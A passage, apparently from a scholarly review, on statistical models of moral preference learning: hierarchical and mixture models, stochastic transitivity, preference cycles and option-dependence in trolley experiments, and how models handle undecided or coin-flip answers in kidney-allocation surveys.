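Fitting a separate model to each person, as the kidney researchers did, keeps disagreement between people from being counted as noise, but it requires many answers per person. A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas, too few to determine one visitor's weights for 20 kinds of character.

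Hierarchical models offer a compromise. The learner assumes that each person has their own weights and that these vary around a population average with a spread that the learner also estimates. A person's estimate then lies between their own data and the average, nearer to whichever is more certain. For a single weight, with a standard error s in the person's own estimate and a standard deviation τ across the population,

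$$\text{estimate}=\text{average}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\text{own estimate}-\text{average}).$$

Suppose that the average weight on a dependant is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. One person's answers from a single session give an estimate of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.6. The hierarchical estimate is then 0.64, because it moves only 0.2 of the way from the average to the person's own estimate. If ten sessions together still gave 1.2, the standard error would fall to about 0.19 and the hierarchical estimate would rise to about 1.0.

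A short survey will make people with unusual views look more ordinary than they are. The formula also assumes that weights cluster around an average. In a population with two camps, the average may be a view that nobody holds, and short surveys would pull the estimates for both camps towards it. A mixture model avoids this by assuming several groups, each with its own weights.

Nowak's AllotNet takes the mixture approach. It contains eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria and combines them for each participant using recorded facts about that person. Nowak tested it on artificial data, where the true weights and groups are known. With 98 million usable choices, it recovered the order of the criteria perfectly but the hidden groups only in part, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nowak has not yet trained it on real judgements. When those data arrive,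 Nowak plans to compare it with a hierarchical model, because several thousand comparisons per group would be too few for AllotNet's more flexible parts. The test shows that the method can find groups of the kind it assumes, but not that real people fall into such groups. AllotNet would also give two people the same weights if the recorded facts about them were the same, even if they disagreed.

A hierarchical model can give each person an order or framing term as well as weights. This would help distinguish two possibilities that Demaree-Cotton leaves open. If framing determines 20% of judgements, it might affect everyone a fifth of the time, or always affect the same fifth of people. Everyone's weights need the same correction in the first case, but most people's need none in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show each person both frames, and only 19 of the 109 articles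 that McDonald and colleagues analysed include experiments that did so.

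## Cycles and dependence on the other options

Even a model with separate weights for each participant assumes that each person has one fixed ranking of the patients, whichever patients are being compared. Someone who favours A over B, B over C and C over A has no such ranking, and neither does someone whose judgement between A and B reverses when C is added as an option.

### Degrees of transitivity

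A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Because answers vary from one occasion to the next, psychologists define transitivity for choice probabilities, where p_AB is the probability of picking A over B. The table lists, in order of strictness, four conditions on p_AC that apply when p_AB and p_BC are both at least one half. It also shows what each condition requires when p_AB is 60% and p_BC is 80%.

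| Condition | Requirement on p_AC | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of p_AB and p_BC | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of p_AB and p_BC | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | The log-odds add up | Exactly 86% |

The Bradley–Terry condition follows from the formula, because B's utility cancels:

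$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}}=\beta[U(A)-U(B)]+\beta[U(B)-U(C)]=\log\frac{p_{AC}}{p_{CA}}.$$

In the example the odds are 1.5 and 4, so the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1. If a person picks A over C 95% of the time, their choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but contradict the model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient. Utilities that reproduce the choice probabilities exist exactly when each option can be assigned a single positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers.

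Failures of strong stochastic transitivity are more serious than failures of additivity because changing the link function cannot repair them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the strong condition holds in every model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to fixed utilities. The strong condition can fail without any cycle. In an earlier example, a person picked A over B 55% of the time, B over D 95% and A over D 60%. Those choices fit the ranking A, B, D and meet the moderate condition, but the strong condition would require the person to pick A over D at least 95% of the time.

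### A cycle of three patients

A simple rule can produce a cycle. Suppose a person gives the kidney to whoever would gain more life if the difference exceeds five years, and otherwise to whoever has waited longer. Patient A would gain 12 years and has waited six, B would gain 16 and has waited four, and C would gain 20 and has waited two. The person picks A over B and B over C, because the gains in each pair differ by only four years and the patient picked has waited longer. But the person picks C over A, because their gains differ by eight years.

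If the person makes each of these choices only 70% of the time, the three log-odds are 0.85 each and sum to 2.54 around the loop, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires a sum of zero. Fitting still produces utilities, because it returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choices, but those utilities depend on which questions the survey contains.

| Pairs in the survey | Fitted ranking | Step between neighbours | Prediction for the pair in the last column | Pair (true frequency 70%) |
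|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | None, all equal | 0 | 50% | Every pair |
| All three, C–A half as often | A, B, C | 0.20 | 40% | C over A |
| No C–A | A, B, C | 0.85 | 16% | C over A |
| No A–B | B, C, A | 0.85 | 16% | A over B |
| No B–C | C, A, B | 0.85 | 16% | B over C |

Whoever writes the questionnaire can therefore make any of the three patients rank first. If the survey leaves out one pair, the model fits the two remaining frequencies perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the problem. A balanced survey avoids the false ranking but makes someone with a clear leaning in each of the three pairs look indifferent. Estimating weights for life-years and waiting time instead of a utility for each patient would not help, since any weighted sum also ranks the three patients.

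Most moral surveys would miss such a cycle. For example, sixty questions drawn at random from millions of possible kidney comparisons will almost never include all three pairings of the same three patients.

### Circular answers from someone with a ranking

One circular set of answers is weak evidence of circular preferences. Patients A, B and D from the running example have utilities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and judges each pair once will give circular answers 21% of the time. Someone answering at random would do so 25% of the time. The eight profiles that Freedman and colleagues used contain 56 groups of three, so some participants probably gave circular answers by chance alone.

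The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. If answers are independent, the log-odds add up if and only if cycles in the two directions are equally likely. In the 21% above, half of the cycles run from A to B to D and back to A, and half run the other way. The answers of the person with the 70% cycle would form a cycle in one direction 34% of the time and in the other 3% of the time.

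The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from choices between gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize fell. Some participants chose by the prize when the chances were close and by the chances when they were far apart, as in the kidney rule above. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed such a tendency in a preliminary test, so his results are weak evidence of how common it is. Regenwetter and co-authors (2011) reanalysed data of this kind and attributed most of the apparent cycles to noise.

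A ranking that changes from moment to moment can also look like a cycle. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A person who has some ranking at every moment must therefore satisfy

$$p_{AB}+p_{BC}+p_{CA}\le 2,$$

however often the ranking changes. A cycle of 65% on each pair sums to 1.95, so it could come from someone who never holds circular preferences at any one moment. A cycle of 70% sums to 2.10 and could not.

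To test for a cycle properly, researchers would need to ask the same person about all three pairs many times, on separate days and mixed in with other questions, and predict the cycle's direction beforehand. Ten repeats of each pair would be just enough to show that a 70% cycle violates additivity, because the summed log-odds would be 2.54, about two standard errors of 1.2 above zero. Ruling out a changing ranking by the same margin would take about 250 repeats of each pair, which is impractical because nobody would consider the same kidney question afresh that many times.

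Moral psychologists do not appear to have run such a test. In the nearest experiments, people judged two trolley cases together. Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, had people judge diverting the trolley onto one person and pushing a person in front of it. People gave more similar answers when they saw the two cases together, often that neither action is permissible, because their intuition in favour of diverting was weaker than their intuition against pushing. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) found that people who considered both problems together stopped distinguishing intended from incidental harm and favoured acting either in both cases or in neither.

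These results suggest that the weight people give to intention depends on whether they compare the cases, which matters for a method that relies on comparisons. They do not establish a cycle, which requires three pairwise judgements.

*When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) reports judgements that may form a cycle. A runaway train will kill nine workers. In one group, 86% favoured diverting it onto a track where it would kill five instead. In another, 71% said that nobody should push a heavy man off a bridge to stop it. When a third group chose among six options, including all of these, 45 people chose pushing the man and five chose the diversion that kills five. Together, the majorities favour diverting over doing nothing, doing nothing over pushing, and pushing over diverting.

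This is weak evidence about any individual. The majorities come from different people, and a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. The comparison of pushing with diverting also comes from a choice among six options, not a pair. When Wiegmann and Meyer offered pushing and doing nothing as two numbered options, instead of asking a yes-or-no question about pushing, 56% chose to push and the cycle disappeared.

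### Longer lists of options

A learner usually collects judgements about pairs of patients, but a hospital has to choose from a waiting list. The Bradley–Terry model extends to lists by assuming that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whichever other patients are on the list.

The philosopher Peter Unger proposed a case in 1996 that challenges this assumption. A trolley is heading for six people. An onlooker can let it run, divert it onto three others, send another trolley with two passengers into its path, or use a remote control to steer a heavy man on motorised roller skates in front of it. Each intervention saves the six but kills the others involved. Unger predicted that most people would accept sacrificing the man when all four options are available, but would reject it if the only other option were to do nothing.

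In *Off Her Trolley?*, Norcross (2008) reports polling several classes of students, randomly split in half. Of those who saw four options, 75% to 85% thought it at least permissible to sacrifice the man. Of those who saw two options, 65% to 75% thought only doing nothing was permissible, except in one class where a slight majority disagreed. All the students said the extra options made no moral difference. If they believed this, they were influenced by something they considered irrelevant.

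Controlled experiments give more mixed results. Using Unger's own wording, Wiegmann and Meyer found that 83% of participants preferred sacrificing the man to doing nothing when those were the only options. With four options, 91% of those who chose one of these two chose to sacrifice him, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they then switched to the train with nine workers, the corresponding figures were 56% with two options and 75% with six, a significant difference.

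This second difference could have arisen without anyone changing their mind about pushing. As a share of all answers, pushing fell slightly, from 56% to 52%, while doing nothing fell from 44% to 17%. People who preferred diverting to doing nothing, and doing nothing to pushing, would have moved to one of the added options. The group's odds between pushing and doing nothing could therefore have changed even if each person kept the same ranking.

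The third experiment avoids this problem because everyone answered the same yes-or-no question about pushing, either before or after seeing the six-option case. Agreement was 29% among people who answered the question first and 74% among those who had already seen the six-option case, a shift of 1.9 in log-odds, or nearly four times Patient A's lead over Patient B. Answering the yes-or-no question first had a smaller effect on the six-option case, lowering the share who preferred pushing to doing nothing from 83% to 56%. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* also reports that added options raised people's ratings of pushing, and that the study's expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people.

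Adding options can also make harmful actions less acceptable. In *Trolley problems in context*, Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) gave 168 students different combinations of pushing one man, diverting a trolley onto two or four people, and letting it kill five. Each student rated every option in one combination, so they could approve of one option without rejecting another.

| Options shown | Approve of pushing | Approve of diverting | Approve of doing nothing |
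|---|---|---|---|
| Push, nothing | 26% | | 58% |
| Divert (two die), nothing | | 79% | 43% |
| Divert (four die), nothing | | 68% | 63% |
| Push, divert (two die), nothing | 12% | 23% | 74% |
| Push, divert (four die), nothing | 38% | 38% | 33% |

Approval of the diversion that kills two fell from 79% to 23% when pushing became available. A wish to avoid an unnecessary death could justify the drop, since pushing kills only one person, but it should also have raised approval of pushing, which was lower in that combination than in any other. Shallow and colleagues interpret the results as a similarity effect, in which a new option takes support mainly from the option it most resembles. Diverting onto two people resembles pushing one, because both save many lives by killing, whereas diverting onto four has nearly the same death toll as doing nothing. Some groups were small (21 people saw the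 last combination), so the percentages are rough.

A similarity effect would distort a kidney model too. Suppose Patient C is nearly identical to Patient B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding C lowers A's share of choices from 62% to 45%. But if the person sees B and C as the same kind of case, A might keep 62% while B and C share the remaining 38%. Fitting the model to these choices would give A a lead over B of 1.2, more than twice the 0.5 inferred from pairs. Correcting for the length of the list would not solve this, because the effect depends on which patients are on the list.

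### When an extra option makes a choice wrong

People may sometimes be right to change their judgement when the options change. Suppose someone can keep both kidneys, donate one to a single patient, or make the same sacrifice to start a chain of swaps that gives two patients transplants. Keeping both kidneys seems permissible, because donating is a real sacrifice. Donating to the single patient would be admirable if it were the only way to help. But when the chain is possible, it seems wrong to donate to the single patient and leave a second without a kidney for no reason.

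Parfit (1996) described a case with this structure, in which someone can make a great sacrifice to save one or both of a stranger's arms. The philosopher Joe Horton turned it into the all-or-nothing problem. Two children face a deadly threat, and you can either save neither or sacrifice your arms and save one or both. If saving neither is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than save only one. Yet a moral view should hardly discourage someone from saving one child if they are willing to.

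Horton answers that what people ought to do depends on what they are willing to sacrifice. Someone unwilling to lose their arms may save neither child, but someone willing to lose them to save one child ought to save both or, if they won't save both, to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that on this view nobody ever goes beyond duty by making a sacrifice, because everyone who makes one was willing to and was therefore obliged to. Pummer instead accepts that saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, but denies that someone who won't save both ought therefore to save neither. In one example, pressing one button saves a hundred children, and pressing another saves the same hundred and also another child's foot, but you die in agony whichever you press. It would be absurd to say that if you aren't going to save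 the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that saving only one child is wrong overall but permissible on the condition that you are not going to save both.

What a learner can infer depends heavily on whether the survey asks which option is morally better or which option someone should choose. Saving both children can be better than saving one, and saving one better than saving neither, regardless of which options are available. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 would represent that ranking. They cannot represent permissibility, because saving one child is permissible when the only alternative is saving neither, but wrong when saving both is also an option, while saving neither is permissible in both cases. A pairwise survey never reveals this change because it never offers all three options together. An act can apparently be wrong and still better than a permissible one, a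 puzzle that Muñoz also tries to explain in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*.

### Redescribing the options

The philosopher Larry Temkin argues, more radically, that "better than" is itself not transitive. A few years of agony seems better than a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. Repeating this step many times leads to a trivial irritation that lasts for an immense period, which seems much better than the original agony. Temkin holds that all of these judgements can be correct, because which considerations matter depends on which two options are being compared. Intensity matters more than duration when comparing agony with irritation, but less when the two pains are similarly intense.

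The Bradley–Terry model makes an extreme prediction from such a series because the odds multiply at each step. If a person makes each of ten judgements between neighbouring steps 80% of the time, the odds are four to one at each step and four to the tenth power overall. A learner given only these judgements would predict, at odds of about a million to one, that the person would judge the irritation worse than the agony.

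In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the economist Hanson replies that moral perception is too noisy to provide evidence of intransitivity. If one sky-watcher in a million wrongly reports an alien spaceship, their reports cannot reveal a real spaceship that one in a billion sees. This is a good reason to distrust an isolated cycle. It is a weaker reason to distrust a series in which most people reverse at the same place, because random errors have no preferred direction. However, a bias that most people share could still produce that pattern.

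Another reply keeps transitivity by describing the options more fully. Saving one child when nobody could save the other is a different act from saving one child and abandoning the other for no reason. If these count as two options, each can have its own fixed utility, and the judgements are consistent. The same move removes cycles, because "A when B is the alternative" and "A when C is the alternative" become separate options, so the three choices in the kidney cycle no longer share any option.

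Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles form 28 pairs. If a learner redescribed each profile differently in every pair, it would have 56 options, each appearing in only one question. It could then match any 28 choice frequencies, including the 70% cycle, but could predict nothing about a pair that the survey left out.

To keep predicting, the learner needs features for the facts about the alternatives that matter. A single added feature, such as whether someone passed up a better outcome that required no extra sacrifice, could capture the all-or-nothing problem, with its weight estimated from questions with three or more options. But choosing features is a moral judgement, and the respondents may disagree with it. Norcross's students gave different verdicts when Unger's extra options were included, yet denied that those options mattered. A feature that made their verdicts consistent would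 treat as a value something they called irrelevant. Treating the difference as bias instead would require deciding which list of options produced the biased verdict. Wiegmann and Meyer note that utilitarians could trust the longer list and their opponents the shorter one.

### Models without a single ranking

Other models drop the single ranking and leave the options as they are. Pukdee and colleagues cite several methods that relax transitivity. A general preference model assigns a score to each pair directly, and requires only that the score for A over B be the negative of the score for B over A. One version gives each option two numbers, say a₁ and a₂ for A and b₁ and b₂ for B, and sets

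$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}}=a_1b_2-a_2b_1.$$

With the two numbers as coordinates, the three patients in the 70% cycle lie evenly spaced around a circle with a radius just under 1, and the formula reproduces all three frequencies. But the model doesn't provide a ranking to act on, because each patient loses to one of the others 70% of the time. A hospital would need a further rule, such as a lottery, which the person may not endorse. The extra flexibility also makes it easier for the model to fit cycles that arise by chance in a short survey.

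A mixture of orderings instead assumes that the person uses one of several rankings on each occasion. Chawla and colleagues give each ordering k its own utilities θ, a probability π_k of being the one in use, and a chance α_k of a random answer. When ordering k is in use, the probability of choosing i over j is

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}.$$

If the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B are equally common, A would be chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 67%. A mixture of rankings cannot produce a stronger symmetrical cycle, so it can fail to fit data that a general preference model can fit.

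Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture mostly on language models' own choices, which are not evidence about how people judge. Seven models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, one drawn from the Moral Machine. Their choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single set of noisy utilities could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were held constant. The mixture usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, and often better. But several models needed more than one ordering even for questions with correct answers. One model ranked Denver third among American cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Separate orderings can therefore reflect confusion as well as separate values, and Chawla and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish separate orderings from errors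 correlated across questions.

The mixture was also fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons, one that protects doctors and executives for 26%, and a third for 15%. These answers come from many visitors, so the orderings may belong to different people.

Fitting a mixture to one person's moral judgements would require far more answers than most surveys collect. A mixture of two orderings has twice as many weights to estimate, and 60 questions are already too few to determine one set exactly.

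## Forced answers from people who are undecided

Most surveys of moral preferences require people to pick one of two options. Someone who cannot decide between two kidney patients still has to click on one, and the learner records the click as a judgement. The Bradley–Terry model represents this indecision by giving the two patients similar utilities, so that each is chosen about half the time.

An even split can come from indifference or from conflict. An indifferent person sees little reason to choose either option, for example because the patients differ only by a month of expected life. A conflicted person sees strong reasons for both and cannot settle between them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, quote an interview participant from a study by Keswani and colleagues who appears to be conflicted. The participant had to choose between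 the two patients of the running example, one gaining 20 years with no dependants and the other gaining 10 years with one. After thinking about what ten years would mean for a child, the participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," a reaction that a one-month difference would rarely provoke.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the utilities, so it cannot distinguish indifference from conflict at any value of β. The distinction still matters for what a hospital should do with the result, because an indifferent person will be content with either choice of patient, but a person in conflict may think that either choice leaves a serious claim unmet.

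### Separate totals for each side

Flanigan and Si keep the reasons for each option apart. Every consideration that favours A adds to a total s_A, in proportion to its weight and to how strongly it favours A, and every consideration that favours B adds to s_B. They call the sum of the totals the valence, r, and the difference the decisiveness, κ:

$$r=s_A+s_B,\qquad \kappa=s_A-s_B.$$

Two thresholds then determine the person's state. If r is below the first threshold, τ_r, the person is indifferent. If r reaches τ_r but the size of κ is less than a fraction τ_κ of r, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person favours the option with the larger total.

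Suppose that the threshold on valence is 0.1 and the threshold on relative decisiveness is 0.2. The table applies them to two questions.

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Valence | Decisiveness | Decisiveness divided by valence | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.71 | Indifference |

The difference is 0.05 in both rows, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices. At β = 10, the value Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, it predicts that the person picks A 62% of the time. In the second row, nearly all the evidence favours A, and the person would pick A if there were more of it.

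The totals also distinguish two questions from the first section that the Bradley–Terry model treats alike. Patient A leads Patient B by 0.5 because ten extra years (1.0) outweigh a dependant (0.5), so the relative decisiveness is one third. The patient who would gain 15 years also leads the one who would gain 10 by 0.5, but the latter has no offsetting advantage, so the relative decisiveness is 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the person would be conflicted about the first pair but not the second.

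To allow for errors, Flanigan and Si pass these quantities through a link function. If the valence is high enough and the link function is logistic, then

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa-\tau_\kappa r)}},\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(-\kappa-\tau_\kappa r)}},$$

and the person reports conflict the rest of the time. In the first row of the table, this gives 20% for A, 8% for B and 72% for conflict. If the learner discards the reports of conflict, A wins 70% of the remaining answers, and the inferred log-odds are 0.87 instead of 0.5. When both thresholds are zero, nobody is ever undecided and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

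The model has no noise at the border of indifference, so a person always reports indifference if their valence is just below 0.1 and never does if it is just above. Real people are unlikely to be this consistent near the threshold.

### A small improvement that settles nothing

Some philosophers think that a person torn between two options may have no preference to discover. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, but neither seems more creative overall. She suggests that conflicts between moral requirements, such as to keep a promise and to avoid unnecessary pain, can have the same structure.

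The small-improvement argument, which *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out in numbered steps, is meant to rule out the possibility that the two kidney patients simply have equal claims. Someone judges that neither A nor B has the better claim. A third patient, A+, is exactly like A but would gain six more months, and so has a better claim than A. If A and B had equal claims, A+ would also have a better claim than B. But the person still cannot say that A+ should come before B, so A and B do not have equal claims.

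If option A is neither better than option B, nor worse, nor equal, no pair of utilities can represent them, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another. The philosopher Joseph Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang holds that they can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par.

Flanigan and Si's thresholds can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the improvement adds 0.12 to the evidence for A in each row of the table. In the first row, the totals become 0.62 and 0.45, and the relative decisiveness rises only to 0.16, so the conflict remains. In the second row, the totals become 0.18 and 0.01, so the indifference ends and the person picks A+. The person would also pick A+ over A, because 0.12 exceeds the valence threshold and there is no opposing evidence.

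A similar argument applies to choice frequencies. Suppose a person picks A over B half of the time and A+ over A 95% of the time, because A+ is better in one respect and worse in none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person must then pick A+ over B 95% of the time. If they pick A+ over B only about half of the time, their choices violate the model and also strong stochastic transitivity, which is a weaker condition.

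However, somebody who is merely uncertain which patient has the better claim could choose in the same way. Defenders of this explanation, whom Chang calls epistemicists, hold that one patient has the better claim or the two are equal, even if nobody can find out which. Suppose a person thinks that a dependant counts for between 5 and 15 years of life, but doesn't know exactly how many. Ten extra years may or may not outweigh a dependant, and adding six months barely changes the probability that they do, but A+ has a better claim than A whatever a dependant is worth.

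A third explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there is no fact about which patient is better. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, accepts that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness. But she replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, whereas arbitrarily declaring one career better than another leaves open whether it really is better. A defender of vagueness could answer that moral questions merely feel more open because more depends on them.

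A learner could represent the undecided person by a range of weights instead of a single one. The person would then prefer one patient to another only if that patient has the higher utility for every weight in the range. If a dependant is worth between 5 and 15 years, this rule ranks A+ above A but leaves both unranked against B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list vector-valued and interval-valued utilities among the ways to model incomplete preferences. Giving each patient a utility interval would not work here, because the intervals of A and A+ would overlap and the model would no longer rank A+ above A. But a range of weights describes the uncertain person just as well as the person with incomparable options, so fitting one does not show which of them gave the answers.

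Additional evidence might show why a person is undecided. If the person is unsure about facts, such as how a parent's death affects a child, their answers should settle when they learn those facts. If the answers don't settle, the options may be incomparable, or the person may need more time or still be unsure how much the facts matter.

A sequence of swaps would better distinguish people who see no ranking from people who are uncertain of it. Suppose the kidney is provisionally assigned to A+. The researcher asks whether giving it to B would be at least as reasonable, and then whether moving it from B to A would be. A person who sees no ranking between B and either version of A can accept both swaps, even though together they replace A+ with the worse option A. An uncertain person who goes by their best estimate cannot accept both, because if B is at least as good as A+ on that estimate,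 it must be better than A. Chang uses such sequences to argue that hard cases are not cases of vagueness, since hard cases rationally permit the swaps and vagueness does not. Random errors could also lead someone to accept both swaps, so the researcher would have to show the person the whole sequence and ask whether they stand by it.

### How people break their own ties

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when a learner fits the Bradley–Terry model to answers from people who must choose even when they are undecided. They created 40 artificial people, each with weights on five features. When the evidence was decisive, these people answered as the model predicts. When they were indifferent or in conflict (with both thresholds at 0.25), they tossed a coin, followed a fixed rule or favoured the candidate most like themselves.

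The learner then used the fitted weights to choose one of five candidates. The table shows how much utility this choice lost compared with choosing by the true weights, as a share of the utility gap between the best and worst candidates.

| How people resolved indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Effect on the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% | No consistent direction |
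| Following the most important feature that was decisive by itself | 1.1% | 17% | Too much weight on the top feature in 38 of 40 runs |
| Favouring the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% | A pull towards the person's own features in 35 of 40 runs |

The fitted weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Most decisions were still good because the weights pointed in roughly the right direction, but a few were badly wrong. Someone who only wants a good choice in a typical case may accept such errors, but they matter more to someone who reads the weights as a description of the person's values.

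These losses may not carry over to real participants. Flanigan and Si drew the weights from a distribution that usually puts most of the weight on one or two features, so many of their simulated people had little conflict between features. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney data, the people with the least stable answers had fitted weights spread over many features.

The simulation also suggests that response stability can depend on how people break ties. Someone who uses a fixed rule, or favours people like themselves, will score 100% for stability on a question they never decided, while someone with the same weights who tosses a coin will look unstable.

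### Letting people flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) compared two groups' answers to 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. A group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while a group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

| | Patient preferred by the majority | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
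| Forced to choose | 83% | 17% | |
| Coin allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |

Neither of the two common ways of handling undecided answers reproduces the forced result. Dropping the coin flips gives the majority's patient 89% of the remaining answers. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips judged equally good, gives that patient 77%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods statistically, but their test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent. On all 15 questions, the same patient had a majority in both groups, so the choice of method would not have changed any winner.

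By a rough calculation, about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin picked the majority's patient when they had to choose. This assumes that the groups were otherwise alike and that the coin attracted only people who would have been undecided anyway. These people leaned in the same direction as everyone else, but less strongly. The 71% is an average, and offering a coin changed the responses to some questions a lot. On one question, the forced group split 54 to 6, but 35 of 62 people chose the coin when it was available.

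McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that may explain such shifts. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The one-drink difference is a small reason, but no other reason opposes it, so it decides the forced answer. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these near-unanimous answers would imply a large difference in utility, even though most respondents thought the difference too small to justify choosing.

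But someone who chooses to flip a coin to allocate a kidney may not be undecided. They might rank the lighter drinker higher and still think that fairness requires an equal chance, or they may want to avoid responsibility for the outcome. McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god".

### Models with a third answer

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties long before anyone applied it to moral questions. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people declare a tie when the momentary difference between two options is too small to notice. Write π_A and π_B for the positive strengths of the options. For a constant θ greater than 1, their model is

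$$P(A)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\theta\pi_B},\qquad P(B)=\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_B+\theta\pi_A},$$

with a tie in the remaining cases. Davidson (1970) instead gave the tie a strength of its own, equal to a constant ν times the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(A):P(B):P(\text{tie})=\pi_A:\pi_B:\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}.$$

For Patients A and B in the running example, Davidson's model with ν = 1 gives 42% for A, 25% for B and 33% for a tie. Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2 gives 45%, 23% and 32%. If a learner discards the ties, the odds of A over B stay at 1.65 to 1 under Davidson's model, as in a forced choice, but rise to 1.94 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's.

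In both models, a tie is most likely when the utilities are equal, and the strength of the reasons behind them makes no difference. Flanigan and Si's formula for conflict is Rao and Kupper's with the constant θ replaced by e^(βτ_κ r), so the zone of indecision widens as the reasons on both sides grow stronger.

McElfresh and colleagues proposed five models, each with a different rule for when a person is undecided. In each model, choosing either patient or flipping a coin has a score, and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The model in which people tend to flip the coin when the patients differ little in utility is mathematically the same as Davidson's model. For forced answers, they assumed that a person who would have flipped the coin either picks a patient at random or repeats the choice until it gives one of the patients.

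A second study gave each person 40 random pairs. It fitted each model to 20 of the person's answers and tested it on the other 20, alongside a standard logistic model, a neural network and random guessing. The table shows the number of people for whom each main model predicted best.

| Model: a person is undecided when | Coin allowed (106 people) | Forced (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The utilities are close | 29 | 26 |
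| The utilities are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both utilities are low | 8 | 1 |
| Both utilities are high | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Never (standard logistic model) | 5 | 4 |
| No stated reason (neural network) | 30 | 61 |

When people could flip a coin, no single account of indecision fitted everyone. Setting aside the people best fitted by a neural network, the largest group seemed to be undecided when the two options had close utilities, but 22 people seemed to hesitate when both patients had strong claims. With only 20 test answers per person, however, chance must have determined which model fitted best for many people. Flanigan and Si describe their notion of conflict as a hybrid of the close-utility and strong-claims accounts.

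McElfresh and colleagues also conclude that the indecision models describe forced answers better than the standard logistic model. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two successful models rest on opposite assumptions about when people are undecided, yet their median fit to the forced answers was identical. Both gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for the standard model.

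Both models score each patient by the full difference in utility between the two patients, positive for one and negative for the other, which doubles the gap between their scores. The researchers limited each weight to between −1 and 1, so if the standard model scored each patient by utility alone, these two models could represent people who were up to twice as consistent as the standard model allowed. The better fit may therefore reflect a higher effective β rather than indecision. Allowing larger weights in the standard model would test this.

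### What an undecided answer adds

Reports of indecision may carry information that forced answers lack. Suppose one patient would gain five more years and the other has a dependant. If a person who makes no errors picks the longer gain, a dependant must be worth less than five years to them. If the person instead reports conflict, and the threshold on relative decisiveness is 0.2, the dependant must be worth between 3.3 and 7.5 years, so the report gives both a lower and an upper bound on the trade-off.

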